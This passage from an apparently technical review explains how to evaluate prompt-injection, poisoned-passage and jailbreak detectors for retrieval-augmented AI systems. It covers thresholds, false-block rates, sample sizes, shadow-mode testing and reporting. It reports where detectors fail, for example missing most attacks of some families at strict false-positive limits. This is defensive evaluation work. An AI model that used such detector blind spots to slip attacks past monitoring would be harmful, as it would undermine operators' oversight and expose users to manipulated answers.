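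Even choosing a threshold by F1, which does depend on the threshold, may not lead to a good one. Shire and Kim trained the same prompt-injection detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but F1 on the ordinary test data stayed within about 0.002 of its average. Presumably nearly all the scores in that test were close to 0 or 1, so the threshold hardly mattered. The false-block rate on the harder harmless prompts varied much more between training runs.

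### When only a few false positives are allowed

AUROC can mislead because it averages over every possible false-block rate, including rates of 30% or 80% that no operator would accept. In Kumar and Sahaym's results on general-knowledge text, the detector that treats short passages as suspicious had an AUROC of 0.806, higher than the perplexity filter's 0.773. At a 5% false-block rate, though, it caught no poisoned passages, while the perplexity filter caught 19.1%. The short-passage detector's AUROC is fairly good because most of the poisoned passages had 33 to 43 words, fewer than a typical clean passage. But many clean passages were shorter still, and the detector would have to block all of those before it blocked any poisoned ones.

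Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, studied this problem in filters for users' prompts, without retrieval. They trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three sets from other sources. The table gives the results, averaged over three training splits, for one of these sets, which combined 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, at a threshold chosen in advance. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught at each false-positive rate.

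| Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.808 | 0.923 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.731 | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.636 | 0.834 | 11.1% | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| RoBERTa with handwritten rules | 0.606 | 0.762 | 27.9% | 44.5% | 53.2% |

The word-frequency detector has the best macro-F1 and AUROC and is also best at a 10% false-positive rate, but DeBERTa is best at 1% and 5%. Adding rules to RoBERTa, another language model, lowered its AUROC but more than doubled the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator who can tolerate few false blocks would therefore choose differently from one who looks only at macro-F1 and AUROC.

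However, DeBERTa's lead is uncertain. Its detection rate at the 5% false-block limit had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training splits, and a 1% limit allows only three false blocks among the 339 harmless prompts.

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made filter. On a more conventional set of injections, it caught 33.3% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the trained detectors they compared it with. On the set with suspicious-looking harmless prompts, it caught one attack out of 339 (0.3%).

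The researchers suspect that poor calibration causes low detection at strict limits, although they did not run a calibration study. Poor calibration can't explain the last three columns of the table, because they read those figures off the ROC curve for the test data. The figures therefore depend only on the order of the scores, which the usual calibration methods don't change. The detectors must have given some harmless prompts higher scores than many attacks. Better calibration could still help an operator who has to fix a threshold before seeing the traffic.

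An evaluator who finds a high AUROC and a high miss rate should also check the miss rate at a matched false-block rate. If the miss rate is much lower there, as with the padded medical passages, the threshold is poorly set and moving it will help. If it is still high, the filter ranks some legitimate items above the attacks, and no threshold will keep both misses and false blocks low.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found large gaps of this kind in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These detectors read signals inside the model. One, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of them with its threshold set for 5% false positives. On Llama-2, MTK's average AUROC over twelve attack families was 0.935, compared with 0.574 for a simple perplexity check. But with thresholds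 set for 1% false positives, the perplexity check caught more attacks, 17.1% against 12.5%. It caught every attack in one family, which adds odd strings of characters to the prompt, but few of the others.

The exact limit on the false-positive rate can also matter a great deal. For that same family on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. It would look nearly useless against these attacks in a comparison at 5% and perfect in one at 8%. Reporting detection at several false-positive rates avoids relying on a single limit.

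The prompts used to set the threshold also affect the result. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On Llama-2, it caught 96.5% of attacks with that threshold and flagged 23.6% of the real users' prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 57.0% and flagged 5.4%. A developer could describe either result as detection at a 5% false-positive target.

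*PromptShield* (2025) reported that the ranking of earlier prompt-injection detectors depended on the metric. PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at low false-positive rates. Even so, InjecGuard caught only 20.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Scoring filters by harm

An evaluator can instead compare filters by expected cost. When Kumar and Sahaym did this with illustrative harm ratios, all the threshold rules they tried made identical decisions on every passage in 12 of 26 tests. In ten of these, the tests mentioned earlier, no passage scored between the ordinary threshold of 0.5 and the cost-based one. In the other two, the harm ratio was 1, so the two thresholds were the same. Such tests can't show whether a cost-based threshold is better or worse than an ordinary one.

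The choice of threshold made a difference on legal text after Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages. The cost-based threshold reduced the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-block rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. Harm per 1,000 questions, measured in false-block equivalents, fell 38%, from 4,195 to 2,585.

These figures imply a harm ratio of 10 and a test in which about 64% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. Few real collections have a share that high, so the last column of the table applies the same error rates to a collection where 1% of retrieved passages are poisoned.

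| | Harm with about 64% poisoned | Harm with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | About 64,000 | 1,000 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 4,195 | 469 |
| Cost-based threshold, about 0.09 | 2,585 | 838 |
| Block every passage | About 3,600 | 9,900 |

When 1% of retrieved passages are poisoned, the cost-based threshold does almost twice as much harm as the ordinary one. The two do equal harm when about 13% are poisoned, so the 38% reduction applies only to heavily poisoned collections. This doesn't refute the cost rule, which would call for a different threshold if the scores were corrected for the lower base rate.

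In the original test, blocking every passage would have done less harm than using the scorer with its ordinary threshold, even though the scorer made few mistakes of either kind. Kumar and Sahaym also applied cost-based thresholds to RAGuard and the perplexity filter in this test. RAGuard's harm fell from 18,460 to 3,915 and the perplexity filter's from 50,100 to 3,725, because both now blocked more than half of the clean passages. Even after this 93% drop, the perplexity filter was slightly worse than blocking everything.

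## How should an evaluation be run so that its numbers hold in use?

The error rates in these comparisons changed with the documents, the threshold and the share of poisoned passages. An operator therefore has to measure a filter inside the system that will use it. Some of the steps should be done before anyone sees the results, because they are of little use afterwards.

### Limits before results

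The operator first writes down who asks the questions, how a wrong or missing answer would harm them, and where in the system the filter acts. The operator uses these facts to set limits before the test: the lowest acceptable containment, the highest acceptable false-block rate per question, the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, and the number of referrals that staff can handle in a day. A team that sets its limits after the test will be tempted to choose ones its filter already meets.

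Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, present software that applies such limits to changes in a RAG system, such as retrieving fewer passages. They did not test safety filters, but the same rule would work for them. Before the final test, the team declares a margin δ, the largest loss of quality it will accept. A cheaper or faster version may then replace the current one only if

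lower confidence limit of (new quality − current quality) ≥ −δ

and the upper confidence limit of the change in cost or response time is below zero. Some problems, such as test questions that leaked into development, rule out a change however much it saves. If the confidence interval extends past the margin, the result is inconclusive and the current system stays.

In two tests by Krueger and colleagues, a new version of the system made about two fewer retrieval calls per question. They often set the margin for an acceptable drop in quality at 0.01. On 571 questions from the CRAG benchmark, the quality score fell by 0.005, which was within the margin. On 249 HotpotQA questions, it fell by 0.041, and RAGWarrant rejected the change. Someone who measured only cost would have counted both changes as successes.

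Strict limits also stop some good changes. In a set of test cases, RAGWarrant's rules rejected 66% of changes and let through none that reduced quality, while choosing by cost alone let through a loss of quality in 25% of cases. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown this is the right balance.

### Legitimate traffic, ordinary and difficult

The best basis for estimating false blocks is a random sample of logged questions, with the passages the retriever returns for them. Someone has to confirm that these passages are clean, for instance by building the test index only from documents of known origin. The operator should also collect difficult legitimate cases, such as security manuals, surprising but correct figures, and new rules that contradict older ones. The operator should report the false-block rate on these cases separately, because their share of the test set is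 arbitrary.

Testing a filter on ordinary prose is a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of text it will screen. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, an October 2026 re-evaluation of fifteen prompt-injection detectors, tested them on text that software tools return to AI agents, which is related to retrieved passages but usually more structured. The harmless text came from replaying the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with no attacker or language model involved. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of these tool outputs. Another, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence.

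A task fails if the detector blocks any output it needs, so the study also counted flagged tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs and 59.8% of tasks. An older version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.5% of outputs but 12.4% of tasks. The equivalent for RAG is the false-block rate per question.

### Attack cases in the form the filter will meet

Each attack case for a RAG filter should be a poisoned passage in the form the retriever delivers, after conversion to text and splitting into chunks. The set should cover every attacker's goal that matters in the application, including making the system refuse to answer. The passages should not share a cue such as the user's exact question or an unusual length. Some of the attacks should come from people who know how the filter works, because detection rates measured on fixed public attacks tend to be too high.

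*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes how easily an evaluation can test the wrong thing. Biswas measured how confident prompt-injection detectors are about the attacks they miss, and discarded three versions of the measurement. One scored malicious instructions alone, although in practice they arrive inside a document. Another used a detector that flagged nearly every document from an unfamiliar source, so it was recognizing the source rather than the attack. A third counted harmless requests, such as recommending a book, as missed attacks. The detectors' average confidence that the missed items were harmless was about 0.99 in two of the discarded versions and between 0.99 and 1.00 in the final one, so the mistakes could not have been detected from that number alone.

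The final version may have a similar problem. Biswas put each instruction at the end of a document, and the detectors read only the first 512 tokens. The paper's check for cut-off inputs covers 250 items with a median length of 19 tokens, which is very short for an email or table with an added instruction. According to the counts in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the benchmark behind the test, BIPIA, has 250 attack strings, so the check may have measured the strings without their documents. If so, the check doesn't show that the detectors saw every attack they missed.

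Overlap between training and test data can make a detector look much better than it is. The table shows the share of attacks caught by four detectors on three benchmarks in the October re-evaluation, with thresholds set for 1% false positives on each. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks flagged at the default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks flagged |
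|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half that BIPIA provides for training. It contains none of the attacks in the test half. But leaving out the training half lowered PIGuard's detection only from 97.9% to 95.1%, so removing exact copies does not make the test independent. The attacks in both halves came from the same process and are placed in the same kinds of emails and tables.

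Training on the wording of an attack helped filters much less than training on text in the format where the attack appears. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, whose audited training sources contained none of the benchmarks' attacks, did best on both agent benchmarks, probably because it had trained on similar structured text.

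Only two of the fifteen detectors had published enough training data to audit. For the others, an operator can reduce the risk by testing with new attacks written into the organization's own documents. False-positive rates measured by others are somewhat more useful than their detection rates. Between the two agent benchmarks, Kendall's τ was 0.67 for false positives but only 0.28 for detection, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated.

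### How many cases

If a filter fails on a share u of attacks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attacks is (1 − u)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a test without failures supports, at one-sided 95% confidence, a failure rate below u. The number of cases required is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − u)

which is roughly 3/u. For u = 5% this gives 59 cases, so 59 independent attacks without a failure support containment of at least 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. An operator who wants to show that fewer than one legitimate question in a thousand is blocked therefore needs about 3,000 of them without a false block. Any failure raises the requirement.

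| Failures seen | Attacks needed for containment of at least 95% | Legitimate questions needed for a false-block rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | About 6,290 |
| 3 | 153 | About 7,750 |

These are minimums, and a good filter can easily fail such a small test. A filter with a true containment rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. The operator should choose the number of cases and the permitted failures in advance, because adding cases until the result passes makes the stated confidence false.

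When a small test finds no failures, evaluators should report an upper limit on the failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluation method, found no errors among 20 components and reports an error rate of at most 13.9%. The limit applies only to cases like those in the test, so testing 59 attacks of one kind gives no assurance about another kind.

Related cases count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction

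effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose 3,000 legitimate questions consist of 300 groups of ten, each about one document, and ρ is 0.1. They are worth about 1,580 independent questions, and with no false blocks the upper limit is roughly 0.19%, not 0.1%. If 59 attacks are rewordings of one attack and always give the same result, they are worth one. The correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final interval. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last result, has likewise completed one trial.

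Asking the same question repeatedly measures how stable the answer is. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a model without a safety prompt answered 313 harmful prompts. After five responses to each, 36 prompts had produced at least one unsafe response. After 25 responses to each, 57 had, although the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.2%. Repeats are therefore useful when a single failure matters, but the test still covers only 313 prompts.

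The same applies to He's building-regulation experiment, where no attacks succeeded against the full defense in 216 answers to 72 questions. The upper limit on the attack success rate is 1.4% if all 216 answers are counted as independent cases, but 4.1% if only the 72 questions are.

### A threshold from separate data

The operator needs at least two sets of cases, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which is about automated triage, not RAG, uses one set to correct for how common positive cases are, a second to choose the thresholds, and a third to measure the missed cases and the share sent to human review.

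Related cases should stay in the same set when the data is split. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a filter at Uber that checks whether conversations with customer-service agents stay within each agent's job. They keep near-duplicates, related conversations and variants of one attack together. Otherwise the final test would contain cases already used to adjust the filter.

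Separate data helps only if it resembles the text the filter will handle in use. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on other kinds of text. ProtectAI-v2 blocked 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The 1% rate was also imprecise because it depended on the four highest-scoring prompts.

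A filter that does well on the data used to develop it can still fail the final test. Krueger and colleagues trained a rule to prevent quality losses. It passed its checks in all four validation rounds but failed on three of four new sets of questions.

A change to the language model can also make an old threshold unsuitable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies detectors that read a model's internal signals and keep the same threshold after the model is updated. It counts a detector as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A RAG operator could use the same rule after changing the model, the retriever or how documents are split.

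### The whole system, with and without the filter

The final test should run every question through the complete system under the four matched conditions that Dahal and Xiong used, with clean or poisoned retrieval and the filter on or off.

For each case, the log should record the item, its score, the threshold, the decision, the passages that reached the model, the answer and the time taken. Pal and colleagues also record the version of the rules in force, so they can tell which version caused a mistake. Referrals need their own category because a false-positive rate can depend heavily on how they are counted, as it did for CASCADE.

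The log should also include cases that never reach the filter. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% in production, but their system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long for the filter. If the false-block rate excludes those rejections and most of those prompts are legitimate, the system rejects at least twice as many legitimate requests as the reported rate indicates.

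A language model used to grade the answers may refuse to judge some of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which studied jailbreak defenses without retrieval, the grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them from successful attacks. Counting these responses as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate against each defense by 7–9 percentage points.

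This error would also have distorted the comparison between defenses. The strongest defense blocked almost everything, so it left the grader few harmful responses to refuse. Its attack success rate would have stayed at 3%, while the rate without a defense would have dropped from 74% to 66%, making the reduction from the defense look about eight points smaller than it was.

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the 240 responses to a second grading model from another developer, which judged 167 to be successful attacks. A person checked 197 of the 240 and agreed with the second model on 151. An evaluator without a second grading model can instead report the attack success rate as a range, counting every abstention as a failed attack for the low end and as a successful one for the high end. For the undefended model, that range was 66% to 75%.

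### Live traffic without enforcement

A filter that passes the final test should next run on live traffic in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but doesn't change the system's answers. Pal and colleagues do this with every new version of their rules, then enforce the new version on a limited share of traffic, with the old one ready to restore.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent's output that had a rule against repeated boilerplate. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. With enforcement on, the mistake would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the following 26-day test. The test is good evidence about false alarms, but it does not show that the monitor can detect a real fault.

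Some of a filter's blocks may be right, so the share of traffic it would block is not its false-block rate. A disagreement between an old and a new version also doesn't show which one is wrong. Pal and colleagues use a stronger model to label sampled conversations without showing it the filter's decision. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

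Shadow mode can't show whether users rephrase a blocked question or give up, or how long referred cases wait for a decision. The operator has to measure these during limited enforcement.

### Cases that nobody flagged

Reviewing only flagged cases can't measure misses, because every missed attack is among the cases that passed. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an algorithm to find patients with a certain condition and then check only the records it selected. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend checking all the selected records and a random sample of the rest. For a filter, this gives

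estimated misses = cases passed × (attacks found in the sample / sample size)

Suppose a filter flags 300 of 100,000 questions in a month, and reviewers find that 60 of the 300 are attacks. They also check a random 1,000 of the 99,700 that passed and find two attacks. Scaled up to all the questions that passed, that is about 199 missed attacks, so the filter caught about 60 of 259, or 23%. Pooling the reviewed cases without scaling up the sample would give 60 of 62, or 97%. If reviewers checked only the flagged questions, the operator would not know of any misses.

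The estimate is rough. Two attacks in 1,000 are consistent with about 24 to 718 misses in the month, so the share of attacks caught could be between 8% and 71%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had the same difficulty when it sampled both flagged and unflagged records. It fell short of its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its intervals were wide.

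Tang and colleagues found that checking more of the records with higher risk scores helps when the misses are concentrated there, but not when the score is a weak guide. Lan and colleagues and Biswas both found that prompt-injection detectors tend to give low risk scores to the attacks they miss, so the score may well be a weak guide for them. Checking a random sample of passed cases can reveal a serious problem, but running known attacks through the same system gives a more precise miss rate.

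Appeals and complaints have the opposite gap, because they cover only the blocks that users notice and contest. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the copyright claims made through YouTube's matching system in 2024, and 0.54% of the automated ones. More than 65% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favor, often because the claimant gave up or did not respond. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of 165 million decisions that users appealed.

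The reversal rate among appeals may overstate how often decisions are wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Successful appeals as a share of all decisions will usually understate it, because many people with a good case never appeal. The undercount is likely to be worse in RAG, because a user can't complain about a discarded passage if the system still gives a plausible answer without it. Only a random sample of blocked items, including passages, can show how many blocks were mistakes.

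### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures by AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful responses and trials. The table below adapts parts of Kaur's reporting template to a RAG filter and adds legitimate traffic, review load and cost.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Application | Users, documents, harm from a miss and from a false block, assumed harm ratio and base rate |
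| Limits | Minimum containment, maximum false blocks, accuracy loss, referrals and delay, with the date they were set |
| System | Versions of the model, retriever and filter; where the filter acts; threshold |
| Legitimate cases | Number, source and dates; difficult cases listed separately |
| Attack cases | Number, goals, planted passages per question, attacker's knowledge of the filter, known overlap with training data |
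| Independence | Groups of related cases, repeats per question, estimated correlation |
| Threshold data | Source and size; how it was kept apart from the final test |
| Containment | Failures out of total at the context, answer and action, with upper confidence limits |
| False blocks | Count out of total for passages and for questions, with upper confidence limits; difficult cases separately |
| Answers | Answered share and clean accuracy with the filter on and off; attacks prevented and introduced |
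| Review | Referrals per 1,000 questions, minutes per case, waiting time, reviewers' errors in both directions |
| Cost | Added response time and computing cost per question; expected total cost over the plausible range of harm ratios |
| Scoring | Rule or grader, agreement with people, abstentions and the range they allow |
| Live test | Dates and traffic; numbers of blocked and passed cases reviewed; estimated misses with an interval |
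| Decision | Accept, reject or inconclusive under the limits; changes that require a new test |
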